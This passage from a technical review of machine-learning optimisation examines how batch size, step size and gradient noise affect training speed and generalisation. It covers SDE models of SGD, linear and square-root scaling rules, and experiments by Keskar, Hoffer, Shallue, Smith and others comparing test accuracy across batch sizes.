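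The equal-step comparison gives large batches an advantage unrelated to noise. In a single pass, 1,000 steps at B = 512 use eight times as many new examples as 1,000 steps at B = 64, whereas in multi-epoch training both draw on the same fixed set. When Vyas and colleagues plotted the CIFAR-5m losses against the number of examples instead, larger batches were worse in both regimes. The experiments therefore show that noise did not help enough to make up for seeing fewer examples. The switching tests are better evidence against a hidden benefit, since they found no lasting difference between the paths. However, they used batches of 512 or 1,024 as a substitute for descent on the exact population gradient.

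Regularisation can help even when there is no training set to overfit. In single-pass runs on CIFAR-5m, Vyas and colleagues found that a small amount of weight decay, which shrinks the weights at every step, lowered the test loss. Noise could in principle have helped in the same way.

### Batch size in language-model training

Developers of language models usually have too much text to train on many times, so they make close to a single pass through it. They typically compare batch sizes at an equal number of tokens, and ask how large a batch can be before training makes less progress per token.

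The usual account of how batch size affects training comes from McCandlish and colleagues. *How to Set the Batch Size for Large-Scale Pre-training?* (Zhou, Huang and colleagues, 2026) restates it as E = E_min + B · S_min, where E is the number of tokens needed to reach a given loss at batch size B, E_min is the number needed with very small batches, and S_min is the number of steps needed with very large ones. At the critical batch size, E_min/S_min, training uses twice the minimum number of tokens and twice the minimum number of steps. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) uses a 2024 formula by Zhang and colleagues, in which the critical batch size is 22.91 · D^0.47, where D is the total number of training tokens. For a run of 10.4 billion tokens, that is about 1.2 million tokens.

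*Rethinking Language Model Scaling under Transferable Hypersphere Optimization* (2026) reports runs of exactly this length, with the step size tuned for each batch size. The best loss varied by less than 0.001 between batches of 256,000 and 1 million tokens, and was within 0.004 at 2 million. From the smallest batch to the largest, the number of steps fell from about 40,000 to about 5,000, and the variance of the noise fell by a factor of eight. Neither change had much effect on the loss within this range.

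Marek, Lotfi and colleagues (2025), in *Small Batch Size Training for Language Models*, trained a model with 30 million weights on 600 million tokens, in sequences of 512, at batch sizes from 1 to 4,096 sequences. They tuned the settings of four optimisers at each size. All four did best at the smallest batch, and the differences between them grew with batch size. The formula for the critical size, extended to a run this short, gives about 600 sequences, so the largest batches were probably wasteful. But the critical size doesn't explain as easily why a single sequence did better than moderate batches.

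Earlier researchers had found that very small batches do worse, and Marek and colleagues attribute this to a setting in Adam. Adam keeps a running average of squared gradients that decays by a factor β₂ per step. If β₂ stays the same as the batch shrinks, the average covers fewer tokens and becomes noisy. They therefore keep the half-life of the average constant in tokens, so β₂ rises from 0.95 at 512 sequences per batch to 0.9999 at one. When they repeated an experiment in which batches of 16 and 32 had done worse than batches of 128 and 256, this correction alone removed the difference.

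They also trained a model with 1.3 billion weights using plain SGD, one sequence at a time and without momentum. SGD matched a standard Adam configuration that used 512 sequences per step, but they tried four step sizes for SGD and kept Adam at its default settings. On GPT-2-small, where they tuned the step size for every optimiser, SGD was slightly worse.

The results of Marek and colleagues are compatible with those of Vyas and colleagues, although Marek and colleagues present them as a contrast. For the same number of tokens, training with small batches takes many more steps, and Marek and colleagues hypothesise that small batches do better because each step can be smaller. Large batches need larger steps to cover the same distance, which requires the gradient to remain accurate further from where it was computed. None of their experiments separates this effect from an effect of the noise.

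The choice of optimiser also affects how much a larger batch helps. *Is your batch size the problem?* (2025) finds that Adam makes more progress per step as the batch grows, while SGD does not, so SGD's critical batch size in language modelling is close to 1. *Beyond a Single Explanation of the Adam-SGD Gap* (Zhang, Islamov and colleagues, 2026) extends the comparison to images, genomes and graphs, with the step size and momentum tuned for each batch size. With the number of examples fixed, larger batches shifted the advantage from SGD to Adam in every domain, though for images this took much larger batches. The study mainly measured training loss, so its results concern speed more than generalisation.

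Zhou and colleagues found a case where the usual formula fails. They trained five models with between 122 million and 1 billion weights, using batches of 64,000 to 7.5 million tokens, all at the same constant step size. Early in training, small batches reached a given loss with fewer tokens, as the formula predicts. Later, small batches needed more tokens than large ones. At a constant step size, every batch size has a lowest loss it can reach, and the batch size that uses the fewest tokens grows as the loss falls.

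This suggests starting with small batches and enlarging them. In a test on a larger model, Zhou and colleagues increased the batch from 2 million to 6 million tokens in four stages of 125 billion tokens each. The training loss stayed below that of a run with a constant batch of 4 million tokens. But the crossing may depend on the constant step size, because lowering η also reduces the effect of the noise. Zhou and colleagues did not tune η separately for each batch size.

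## Noise scale and effective step size

Lowering the step size η or increasing the batch size B reduces the effect of sampling noise. The standard model of SGD is a stochastic differential equation in which the strength of the noise depends only on the ratio η/B, called the noise scale or temperature. This model explains why researchers often raise step size and batch size together, and it is the main theoretical basis for the claim that small batches generalise better because of their noise. But the model assumes small steps, and one rival explanation is that large steps improve generalisation.

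### From discrete steps to a differential equation

When the batch is much smaller than the training set, the sampling noise in a step has covariance Σ/B. If the batch contains enough independent examples, the central limit theorem makes this noise roughly Gaussian, and the update becomes

θₜ₊₁ ≈ θₜ − η · ḡ(θₜ) + √(η · η/B) · ν,

where ν is a Gaussian vector with mean zero and covariance Σ. Brownian motion, a random walk in continuous time, builds up variance in proportion to the time elapsed. If each step counts as a time η, the update is therefore an approximate simulation of

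dθ = −ḡ dt + √(η/B) · Σ^½ dW,

where W is Brownian motion. The step size and the batch size enter this equation only through η/B. An epoch has N/B steps and lasts a time ηN/B, which is N times the noise scale. Two runs with the same noise scale and the same number of epochs therefore follow the same equation for the same time, and the model predicts that they perform equally well on training and test data.

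This prediction gives the linear scaling rule, under which the step size doubles when the batch size doubles. On CIFAR-10, η = 0.1 and B = 128 give a noise scale η/B of 0.00078, and an epoch takes 390 steps, or 39 units of time (η times the number of steps). With η = 0.2 and B = 256, the noise scale is the same, and an epoch takes 195 steps, which is also 39 units of time.

Smith and colleagues show that the rule holds even if the noise in each step is not Gaussian. If the gradient barely changes over n steps, those steps together move the weights by −nηḡ and add noise of variance nη²Σ/B. One step with n times the step size and n times the batch size also moves them by −nηḡ, and its noise has the same variance, (nη)²Σ/(nB) = nη²Σ/B. The argument holds only if nη is far below the stability limit of 2/sharpness.

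Other optimisers need different scaling rules. Adam divides each gradient by its typical size, which falls like 1/√B when noise dominates the gradient. A larger batch therefore lengthens Adam's steps even at a fixed η. *On the SDEs and Scaling Rules for Adaptive Gradient Algorithms* (2022) derives a square-root rule, in which the step size doubles when the batch size quadruples. *Adaptive Methods through the Lens of SDEs* (2024) warns against deriving such rules from the differential equation alone. For example, SGD's equation stays the same when the batch size and step size both double, although training then takes half as many steps.

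### A worked example with momentum

Linear regression with a single weight shows how far the rule holds. Suppose the inputs are Gaussian with variance 1, the labels contain noise of variance 1, and every batch consists of new examples. The sharpness is then 1. After long training, the weight fluctuates around its best value, and the differential equation predicts a variance of about half the noise scale. Ziyin and colleagues derive the variance for real, discrete steps. In this example their formula reduces to

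variance = (η/B) / (2 − η − 2η/B).

With momentum, the effective step size η/(1 − β) replaces η in the noise scale. The lone η in the denominator becomes the effective step size times (1 − β)/(1 + β), a factor of 1/19 when β = 0.9. The noise scale is 0.01 throughout the table, and the differential equation predicts a variance of about 0.005 at that scale.

| Batch size | Effective step size | Variance, no momentum | Variance, β = 0.9 |
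|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.0051 | 0.0051 |
| 10 | 0.1 | 0.0053 | 0.0051 |
| 100 | 1 | 0.0102 | 0.0052 |
| 190 | 1.9 | 0.125 | 0.0053 |
| 1,000 | 10 | diverges | 0.0069 |
| 4,000 | 40 | diverges | diverges |

Without momentum, increasing the step size in proportion to batch size (linear scaling) works well up to a batch of about 10, doubles the variance at 100 and makes training diverge at 198 or more. With momentum, linear scaling can continue to batches about 19 times as large, because gradients of opposite sign along a steep direction partly cancel in the running total.

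Ziyin and colleagues also say that their formula explains why the rule fails at very small batch sizes, which they attribute to a correction proportional to 1/B² with no matching factor of η. But the coefficient of that correction is itself proportional to η, so the correction depends on η/B and hardly changes when η and B shrink together. Their formula therefore predicts failure only at large step sizes.

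### Where noise sets the step size and where curvature does

Smith and colleagues use the model to divide training into two regimes. In the noise-dominated regime, where batches are small, the best step size is the one that gives the best noise scale, so it grows in proportion to the batch size B. In the curvature-dominated regime, where batches are large, the step size that would give the best noise scale is too large to be stable. The best usable step size therefore stays just below the stability limit of 2/sharpness, and the noise scale falls as the batch grows.

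Suppose the best noise scale is 0.001 and the sharpness is 10. The step size cannot exceed 0.2, so the best noise scale can be reached only up to B = 200. At B = 2,000 the noise scale is at most 0.0001. In experiments with an image classifier, the best step size without momentum grew in proportion to B up to about 512 and then stayed constant. The change between regimes was often sharp.

The theory also predicts that with small batches, SGD will do equally well with and without momentum at the same effective step size. With large batches, SGD with momentum should do better, because momentum allows a larger effective step size before training becomes unstable.

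Wang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Momentum in large-batch training*, derive this for regression in a single pass over D examples. Let x be the effective step size divided by B. Apart from constants and an early transient, the error is

(D · x)⁻ˢ + σ²x,

where s is larger for easier targets and σ² is the variance of the label noise. The first term is what the model has not yet learned and the second is the error from noise. Both depend on x alone, so the best x is the same at every batch size. Plain SGD is stable only for x up to about 1/B, while momentum with a suitable β can keep x at its best value for much larger batches. With s = 0.3 and D = 16,384, their formulas put the largest batch that wastes no data at about 9 for SGD and about 390 with momentum, ignoring constants. On ImageNet, a ResNet-18 with momentum matched plain SGD's best result and kept it over a wider range of batch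 sizes.

Nesterov momentum, which computes the gradient at a point slightly ahead of the current weights, does not fit this description. Wang and colleagues show that when its effective step size is large, it adds less noise than that step size implies, so large batches can use data more efficiently than small ones.

The claim that noise improves generalisation needs a further assumption. Smith and colleagues conjecture that some noise scale gives the best test accuracy, and that this scale does not depend on how long training lasts. If so, all batch sizes in the noise-dominated regime can do equally well, and only a batch large enough to reach the curvature limit will do worse. Comparing B = 64 with B = 128, each with its best step size, therefore cannot test the conjecture.

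### What the dispute is about

Smith and colleagues argue that very large batches generalise worse because they produce too little noise, even when each batch size is trained with its best step size and for the same number of steps. Shallue and colleagues attribute much of the reported gap to experiments that did not retune the step size for large batches or that gave them fewer steps. If these were the only causes, retuning the step size and training for enough steps would close the gap.

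If full-batch gradient descent (GD) still generalises worse than SGD after careful tuning, the cause could be either the missing noise or a step size that curvature has kept too small. Large steps have effects even without noise, such as the penalty on steep regions in the modified loss. To separate the two causes, one could ask whether GD would catch up if it gained noise at the same step size, and whether it would catch up if it could take larger steps without noise.

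The usual experiments vary one setting and cannot answer either question:

- Raising B from 128 to 50,000 at η = 0.1 removes the noise, but 0.1 may also be too small a step for an exact gradient. At equal epochs, GD also takes far fewer steps.
- Lowering η from 0.1 to 0.01 at B = 128 cuts the noise scale to a tenth. It also cuts the distance covered in a given number of steps and the penalty from finite steps to about a tenth, and it raises the sharpness at which training becomes unstable.
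- Raising both together keeps the noise scale constant but changes the step size.

Separating the two explanations requires controlling the noise by some means other than the batch size. Li, Malladi and Arora (2021) did this in *On the Validity of Modeling SGD with Stochastic Differential Equations (SDEs)*. They trained one network on CIFAR-10 by GD, by SGD with B = 125, and by GD with added Gaussian noise whose covariance matched that of SGD at every step. All three runs used η = 0.8 and the same schedule. Test accuracy was 75.5% for GD, 89.4% for SGD and 89.3% for GD with noise. Because the step size and the number of steps were equal, noise accounts for the difference of about 14 points.

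This answers the first question for one step size. It does not show how well GD could do at its own best step size, because η = 0.8 may suit noisy training but not GD. A complete experiment would vary the step size and the strength of the added noise independently, give every run the same number of steps, and compare each noise level at its best step size. It would also have to check whether GD only needs more steps to reach the same point.

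### How well the model describes finite steps

The mathematical justification for the differential equation applies to small η. *Stochastic Modified Equations and Dynamics of Stochastic Gradient Algorithms I* (2018) proves that the equation approximates SGD, with or without momentum. In the first-order form, the average of any smooth function of the weights over a fixed training time differs between SGD and the equation by at most a constant times η. The constant is unspecified, and Li and colleagues note that the proof needs unrealistically small steps.

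Ankirchner and Perko (2024) show that gradient flow, which has no noise, satisfies the same kind of bound, because the noise fades as η shrinks at a fixed batch size. In the one-weight example, the variance is about η/(2B), so leaving the noise out of the model causes an error proportional to η. The first-order theorem is therefore not evidence that the noise term matters.

At large η the first-order model can fail completely. For GD on the loss ½λw², the model's equation predicts that the loss shrinks like e^(−2λt) whatever the step size, but GD diverges when η exceeds 2/λ. *On the Interaction of Batch Noise, Adaptivity, and Compression, under $(L_0,L_1)$-Smoothness* (2025) uses this case to show that the model misses the limit on the step size. *Unbiased and Sign Compression in Distributed Learning* (2025) acknowledges such failures and defends these equations as simplifications that aid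 intuition.

*On Learning Rates and Schrödinger Operators* (2020) notes that the step size remains in the limiting equation for SGD, through the noise, but not in the one for GD. In this model, a larger step can therefore only add noise or cover more time. The model leaves out any benefit that large steps might have in themselves, so a good fit between the model and an experiment does not rule out such a benefit.

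Li and colleagues test the model on real networks with an algorithm called SVAG, because simulating the equation directly would require the full-batch gradient and the noise covariance at every tiny step. SVAG replaces each SGD step with l steps of size η/l and amplifies the noise to compensate. Each small step combines the gradients of two independent batches with the coefficients (1 + √(2l − 1))/2 and (1 − √(2l − 1))/2. For l = 5 these are 2 and −1. They add up to 1, so the average gradient is unchanged, and their squares add up to 5, so the noise has five times the variance. The noise scale stays at η/B, and they prove that SVAG approaches the differential equation as l grows, even when η is not small.

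For a 32-layer residual network trained on CIFAR-10 with B = 128 and η = 0.8, validation accuracy stayed close to that of SGD for every l up to 32, so the network's generalisation did not depend on finite steps. At B = 1,024 and η = 6.4, which linear scaling treats as equivalent, SGD did worse while the differential equation still did well, so the large steps themselves caused SGD's worse result.

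This result is hard to reconcile with the step-splitting experiment of Smith, Dherin and colleagues, in which smaller steps lowered test accuracy. But their network had no batch normalisation, and they took all the small steps on the same batch, whereas SVAG draws new batches for each step. Whether finite steps matter may depend on such details.

Li and colleagues also derive a condition under which linear scaling must fail for networks with normalisation layers that have reached a steady state. Let r be the noise variance tr Σ/B divided by the squared length of the full-batch gradient, |ḡ|². If the batch size and step size both grow by more than a factor of 2(1 + r), then the size of the weights, the size of the gradient or the strength of the noise must change by more than a factor of √2. For r = 3 at B = 128, the rule fails beyond B = 1,024. In general, the batch size limit is 2(B + tr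 Σ/|ḡ|²), so linear scaling fails once the batch gradient is no longer mostly noise. For three image classifiers, they used a single small-batch run to predict fairly accurately the batch size at which test error would start to rise.

### Non-Gaussian and dependent noise

The assumption that the noise is Gaussian seems to matter least. In the CIFAR-10 comparison, Gaussian noise did as well as real sampling noise, and linear scaling requires only that the noise summed over several steps be well behaved.

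The weights can still have outliers. Ziyin and colleagues study how often the weight in the one-weight example strays far from its best value. They summarise this with an exponent, the order of the lowest infinite moment of the weight's distribution, so a lower exponent means more outliers. The exponent is about 2B/η − B for discrete SGD, compared with 2B/η + 1 in the continuous theory. With B = 1 and η = 0.5, these are 3 and 5, so discrete SGD is less stable than the continuous theory suggests. Schertzer and Pillaud-Vivien (2024), in *Stochastic Differential Equations models for Least-Squares Stochastic Gradient Descent*, prove that heavy tails also appear in the continuous model and depend on the step size. In both cases, ordinary data can produce heavy tails because the noise grows as the weights move away from the minimum.

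The assumption that noise is independent between steps fails more often. Shuffling makes the noise within an epoch cancel out, which Kühn and Rosenow found reduces the variance of the weights in flat directions. The equation that assumes independent noise misses this effect.

Perko (2025), in *Towards Continuous-Time Approximations for Stochastic Gradient Descent without Replacement*, raises a second problem for the case where the equation describes descent on the population loss. Independent noise then implies that every example is new, but shuffled SGD sees new examples only in its first epoch. Perko replaces Brownian motion with a process whose total movement is the same in every epoch, but whose path within an epoch depends on the shuffling. For strongly convex losses and a gradually decreasing step size, the weights settle at a random point instead of the minimum of the population loss.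 In linear regression, that point has the same mean and covariance as the least-squares fit to N examples. The repeated part of the noise is thus the sampling error of the training set, which is the subject of Roberts's argument.

Linear scaling can also fail when the data are correlated. When Smith and colleagues trained a recurrent language model on text, the best step size grew in proportion to √B at small batch sizes. They suggest this happened because consecutive batches contained neighbouring passages, so their gradients were not independent.

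### When a larger noise scale helps

Even where the model holds, more noise is not always better. In *Dissecting the Effects of SGD Noise in Distinct Regimes of Deep Learning*, Sclocchi, Geiger and Wyart (2023) varied both the noise scale and the size of the network's initial output. When the initial output is large, tiny changes in the weights are enough to fit the data and the network behaves almost like a linear model (the lazy regime), whereas a network with a small initial output has to learn new features. They trained on two-class versions of MNIST and CIFAR-10 until the training loss was exactly zero, so every run had enough steps to fit the data.

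The lowest test error came from feature learning, at a noise scale a fixed fraction below the point where training diverged. In the lazy regime the results depended on the network and on the number of examples:

- A fully connected network on 1,024 MNIST images got slightly worse as the noise grew, then improved just before training became unstable.
- A convolutional network on 1,024 CIFAR-10 images only got worse.
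- With more CIFAR-10 images, the convolutional network first got worse and then better.

More noise and a smaller initialisation scale both take a network out of the lazy regime, but they sometimes had opposite effects on test error. Sclocchi and colleagues do not establish what determines whether noise helps.

In the lazy regime, they found that the noise scale at which noise starts to matter falls roughly like one over the square root of the number of training examples, so a hundred times as much data lowers it about tenfold. A noise scale that has no effect with a small training set may therefore matter with a large one. Their main experiments varied the noise scale by changing η at a fixed batch size, which on its own cannot separate the effect of noise from that of step size. They checked separately that their batches were small enough for η/B to govern training.

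They explain the threshold with a perceptron, a linear classifier. Noise increases the weights in directions irrelevant to the task, in proportion to η/B. To classify an example near the class boundary correctly, the useful weight must outgrow the irrelevant ones. A larger training set contains examples closer to the boundary, so noise and data together force the useful weight to grow and training to last longer.

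Sclocchi and Wyart (2023), in *On the different regimes of stochastic gradient descent*, use the same model to find a limit on linear scaling that does not come from curvature. By the end of noise-dominated training, the weights have grown to a size of about (η/B) · P^γ, where P is the number of training examples and γ depends on how densely they lie near the boundary. The first step moves the weights by about η, so if B exceeds P^γ, that step overshoots the final size and η/B no longer determines the result. For 8,192 examples and γ = ½, this happens above a batch size of about 90, ignoring constants.

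Sclocchi and Wyart found the same three regimes in a fully connected network on MNIST and a convolutional network on CIFAR-10. In one, η/B governed training, in another the first step did, and in the third the noise was so weak that SGD behaved like GD. The largest batch size for which η/B governed training grew as a power of the training-set size, so a limit measured on a small subset of the data is too low for the full set.

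## Test accuracy at different batch sizes under equal budgets

Most of the argument about large batches and test accuracy still rests on experiments that four groups ran between 2016 and 2020. Each later group corrected a flaw in earlier work, such as giving large batches too few steps or using a step size chosen for small ones. Large batches still reduced test accuracy somewhat after these corrections, but in certain networks only when a batch held a large share of the training set.

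### Training until the loss stops falling

In *On Large-Batch Training for Deep Learning* (2016), Keskar, Nocedal and colleagues compared batches of 256 examples with batches that held a tenth of the training set. They trained six networks with Adam from five random starting points each, until the training loss stopped improving. The datasets included TIMIT, a collection of speech recordings, and CIFAR-100, a version of CIFAR-10 with 100 classes.

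| Network | Data | Test accuracy, B = 256 (%) | Test accuracy, a tenth of the data (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | MNIST | 98.03 | 97.81 |
| Fully connected | TIMIT | 64.02 | 59.45 |
| Shallow convolutional | CIFAR-10 | 80.04 | 77.26 |
| Deep convolutional | CIFAR-10 | 89.24 | 87.26 |
| Shallow convolutional | CIFAR-100 | 49.58 | 46.45 |
| Deep convolutional | CIFAR-100 | 63.08 | 57.81 |

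Average training accuracy was above 98% in every case, so the large-batch runs also fit the training data. In the runs that Keskar and colleagues plotted, test accuracy levelled off instead of peaking and then falling, and they concluded that stopping earlier would not have helped. They attributed the gap in test accuracy between small and large batches to the sharper minima that large batches reach.

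They next tested when in training small batches matter. They trained at B = 256 for 100 epochs and saved the weights after each one, then trained for another 100 epochs with large batches from each saved point. Starting from weights saved after only a few small-batch epochs did not help large-batch training, but starting from later ones led to good test accuracy. This suggests that the early part of training decides the outcome, although the later starting points had also received more small-batch steps.

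The comparison by Keskar and colleagues had three weaknesses. It used the same step size at both batch sizes, as Shallue and colleagues point out. All six networks used batch normalisation, which behaves differently at different batch sizes. And on CIFAR-10 the large batches allowed only 10 steps per epoch, compared with about 195 for the small ones, so a large-batch loss that seemed to have levelled off might have fallen further with more training or a different step size.

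The gap also depended on the rest of the training setup. When Keskar and colleagues randomly flipped, rotated and shifted the training images, test accuracy with large batches came within about 1.5 percentage points of that with small batches on two of the convolutional networks and exceeded it on the other two.

### More steps and ghost batches

During training, a batch normalisation layer takes each unit's values across the batch, subtracts their mean and divides by their standard deviation. The network's output for one image therefore depends on which other images share its batch. The estimated mean is typically off by about 9% of a standard deviation with 128 images, and by about 1.6% with 4,096. Raising the batch size therefore reduces this noise as well as the noise in the gradient.

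Hoffer and colleagues used ghost batch normalisation to separate the batch size for normalisation from the batch size for the gradient. They divided a batch of 4,096 images into 32 "ghost" batches of 128 and normalised each ghost batch with its own mean and standard deviation, but still averaged the gradient over all 4,096 images. At test time the layer used running averages from training, as usual.

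They also changed the step size. The noise in one SGD update has a covariance of about η²Σ/B, so when the batch grows 32-fold, multiplying η by √32, or about 5.7, keeps the noise per step the same. They clipped the gradients in the first few steps to prevent divergence. They also tried leaving η alone and multiplying each example's gradient by a random factor with mean 1, which restores the noise without lengthening the average step. This performed about as well, so they used the simpler step-size rule. Dropout and label noise, which add noise with a different structure, did not help close the gap.

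Finally, they lengthened every phase of the training schedule so that the large-batch run made as many updates as the small-batch run. They had noticed that the distance of the weights from their starting point grew with the logarithm of the number of updates at every batch size, and suspected that the weights in large-batch runs had not moved far enough. The table gives validation accuracy as they added the changes one by one. The small batch was 128 images, or 256 for the Wide-ResNet.

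| Network and data | Small batch (%) | B = 4,096 (%) | Larger step size (%) | Ghost batches added (%) | Equal steps added (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-44, CIFAR-10 | 92.83 | 86.10 | 89.30 | 90.50 | 93.07 |
| VGG, CIFAR-10 | 92.30 | 84.10 | 88.60 | 91.50 | 93.03 |
| Shallow convolutional, CIFAR-100 | 61.25 | 51.50 | 57.38 | 57.50 | 63.20 |
| Wide-ResNet, CIFAR-100 | 73.70 | 68.15 | 69.05 | 71.20 | 73.57 |

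For ResNet-44, the larger step size recovered 3.2 of the 6.7 points lost, ghost batches another 1.2, and the extra steps the rest. These shares could change if the corrections were applied in a different order. On ImageNet, an AlexNet trained with batches of 8,192 for the full number of steps reached 59.5%, compared with 57.1% for the small batch. Hoffer and colleagues concluded that the gap comes from too few updates and that large batches have no inherent generalisation problem.

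This result is also hard to reconcile with the idea that accuracy depends on the noise scale η/B. Under the square-root rule, the noise scale at B = 4,096 was about 18% of its value at B = 128, but accuracy did not fall. However, sampling noise was still present, since 4,096 images are 8% of CIFAR-10, and the step size was set by the rule without tuning.

### Tuning every batch size separately

Shallue and colleagues objected to rules of this kind and tuned the training settings separately for each batch size. They trained 168,160 models on 35 combinations of network, data and algorithm. For most batch sizes, they tried 100 random settings of the step size, the momentum and, where they used one, the decay schedule. If the best setting was near the edge of the range, they searched again over a different range.

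Increasing the batch size never increased the number of steps needed to reach a target error. Doubling the batch size halved the number of steps only up to a certain batch size, which ranged from 16 to 8,192 depending on the network, the data and the algorithm.

This variation explains some earlier reports that large batches reduce test accuracy. Masters and Luschi found in 2018 that ResNet-8 did worse on CIFAR-10 at batch sizes above 16, using plain SGD and a fixed number of epochs. Shallue and colleagues confirmed that, with plain SGD, doubling the batch size halves the steps needed only up to a batch size of 16, but found that Nesterov momentum extends this range to 256. Fixing the number of epochs puts batch sizes beyond this range at a disadvantage, because they get fewer updates than they need.

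They also compared the lowest validation error that any setting reached within a budget. Larger batches did better with equal steps, and smaller batches did better with equal epochs. On MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, where they trained until performance had nearly stopped improving, the differences between batch sizes were small enough that they could have come from chance. They found no evidence that larger batches degrade performance on new data.

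Their own ImageNet results complicate this conclusion. With batches above 16,384, ResNet-50 could not reach the target error of 25% within the training budget until they added label smoothing, which trains a network to assign slightly less than full probability to the correct label. Label smoothing lowered the error by up to one percentage point at large batch sizes and had no apparent effect at small ones. A stronger L2 penalty and random Gaussian noise in the gradients had both failed to control the overfitting. Shallue and colleagues interpret this as a sign that noise from small batches can act as a regulariser, but that other regularisers can replace it.

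The design was better at measuring speed than at detecting a small loss of final accuracy. If every batch size reaches the target, the experiment cannot show which could have reached a lower error. The direct comparison of final quality used small networks on easy images, where there was little to gain, and language models that were still improving when the budget ran out, which leaves little room for overfitting. Using each run's best validation error also hides any later decline in performance. Shallue and colleagues add that small batches had more chances to record a low validation error by luck, whereas large batches that missed the target got a second search.

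### Equal steps with a tuned step size

Smith and colleagues compared batch sizes using equal numbers of steps, a tuned step size and a network that can overfit, a combination missing from earlier work. Comparisons with equal epochs could not show whether sampling noise improves generalisation, because large batches then do worse on both the training set and the test set.

They trained their main network, a 16-4 Wide-ResNet with 16 layers four times as wide as in a standard residual network, on CIFAR-10 for 9,765 updates at every batch size. They used a momentum of 0.9, an L2 penalty of 0.0005, and random crops and flips. They also used ghost batches of 64 at every batch size, which kept the noise from batch statistics the same. The step size was constant for the first half of training and then halved every 488 steps. For each batch size, they searched over initial step sizes, ran each one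 15 times, and averaged the best 12 runs.

| Batch size | Epochs | Test accuracy (%) | Final training loss | Best effective step size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | 50 | 93.5 | 0.232 | 4 |
| 512 | 100 | 94.2 | 0.171 | 4 |
| 1,024 | 200 | 94.5 | 0.107 | 8 |
| 2,048 | 400 | 94.9 | 0.058 | 8 |
| 4,096 | 800 | 94.7 | 0.025 | 16 |
| 8,192 | 1,600 | 94.6 | 0.017 | 4 |
| 16,384 | 3,200 | 92.5 | 0.019 | 32 |
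| 32,768 | 6,400 | 89.9 | 0.039 | 32 |

Test accuracy rises at first because larger batches process more images in the same number of steps. It then falls by 5 points between B = 2,048 and B = 32,768, even though the two largest batches reach a lower training loss than B = 2,048. Neither too few steps nor a failure to minimise the training loss can explain this fall. Smith and colleagues also trained B = 16,384 for fewer steps, in case it had trained for too long, but its test accuracy did not improve.

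Discarding the worst 3 of 15 runs probably inflates accuracy most for the largest batches, because their results varied most. The standard deviation was 0.6 to 0.7 points for the two largest batches and about 0.1 for the others. Choosing the step size by its test accuracy also raises every figure slightly.

They repeated the comparison on other networks, again with an equal number of steps and a tuned step size. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts the next word, and the autoencoder's error measures how badly it reconstructs its input, so lower is better for both.

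| Network and data | Steps | Best result | Result at a larger batch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16-4 Wide-ResNet without batch normalisation, CIFAR-10 | 156,250 | 94.6% at B = 128 | 93.0% at B = 2,048 |
| 28-10 Wide-ResNet, CIFAR-100 | 9,765 | 80.2% at B = 2,048 | 78.1% at B = 8,192 |
| 28-10 Wide-ResNet without batch normalisation, CIFAR-100 | 156,250 | 79.4% at B = 128 | 74.2% at B = 2,048 |
| Recurrent language model, Penn Treebank | 16,560 | perplexity 81.7 at B = 64 | perplexity 92.2 at B = 256 |
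| Autoencoder, MNIST | 156,250 | error 2.91 at B = 64 | error 2.98 at B = 4,096 |

The language model is the clearest case of overfitting, since its training perplexity fell from 23.3 to 15.7 while its test perplexity rose. The autoencoder hardly changed. The networks without batch normalisation lost accuracy at much smaller batch sizes, so batch statistics cannot be the cause of the drop in accuracy. On CIFAR-100 with batch normalisation, accuracy fell further to 72.2% at B = 16,384, but the training loss was also slightly higher than at B = 2,048, so part of that drop may be a failure to fit the data.

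The noise scale, here the effective step size divided by B, only partly explains these results. The 16-4 Wide-ResNet did best at a noise scale of 0.0039 both with and without batch normalisation, although the step sizes differed by a factor of 16. Both runs lasted 400 epochs, so the differential-equation model would treat them as equivalent. On CIFAR-100, however, the best noise scales with and without normalisation differed by a factor of ten.

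Within the main table, accuracy also does not fall steadily as the noise scale falls. At B = 8,192 the noise scale was about 0.0005 and accuracy was 94.6%, while at B = 16,384 it was about 0.002 and accuracy was 92.5%. After correcting for batches that cover a large share of the training set, the larger batch still had about three times as much noise. The estimates of the best step size are rough, since at B = 32,768 effective step sizes from 1 to 32 gave accuracies within one standard deviation of the best. But the table is stronger evidence for the drop in accuracy at very large batches than for the noise scale as its cause.

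The comparison may also disadvantage large batches, because Smith and colleagues tuned only the step size and kept the momentum and L2 penalty fixed. Shallue and colleagues had found that the best momentum changes with batch size and that label smoothing can help only large batches, so a recipe designed for large batches might have recovered some of the lost accuracy.

### Training length and the best step size

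Smith and colleagues tested their conjecture that the best noise scale does not depend on how long training lasts. They trained the 16-4 Wide-ResNet at B = 64, with budgets from 50 to 6,400 epochs. The step size that gave the lowest training loss fell by a factor of 16 over this range. The step size that gave the highest test accuracy fell by only a factor of 2, and without batch normalisation it did not change.

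In these runs the initial step size also fixed the final one, which was about a thousand times smaller, so Smith and colleagues then tuned the two separately. The initial step size that maximised test accuracy stayed constant for budgets above 400 epochs, while the best final step size fell quickly as training grew longer. The best step sizes for test accuracy were consistently higher at the start of training and lower at the end than the best ones for training loss. This agrees with the warm-start experiment of Keskar and colleagues, in which the early epochs also mattered most.

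Smith and colleagues take these results as support for the conjecture. But they used a batch size of 64 throughout, so η and η/B changed together, and the results are as consistent with an optimal step size as with an optimal noise scale.

The autoencoder was an exception. Its best step size for test error shrank as the budget grew, because at larger step sizes it began to overfit before the first reduction in step size. Smith and colleagues think early stopping matters more for this network than gradient noise. They limit their conclusions to the schedule and architectures they tested, and accept that someone with enough computing power might find equally good schedules that don't follow their pattern.

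### Comparisons from 2025 and 2026

Recent papers on images have mostly returned to setting the step size by a rule. *Exact information accounting for SGD methods* (2026) reports that a 28-4 Wide-ResNet had a generalisation gap in loss of 0.306 at B = 8,192 and 0.180 at B = 128, with step sizes scaled by the square root of the batch size. The direction agrees with Smith and colleagues' results. Hoffer and colleagues also used the square-root rule, but still found a gap in accuracy until they added more steps, so the difference in loss does not isolate the effect of noise.

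*Tula* (2026), which describes a system for choosing batch sizes in distributed training, reports much larger drops in test accuracy than any of the tuned comparisons. AlexNet fell from 82% at B = 128 to 37% at B = 2,048, and MobileNetV3 from 80% at B = 256 to 20% at B = 8,192. These drops look like failed training, and the paper describes the damage as one of "convergence quality".

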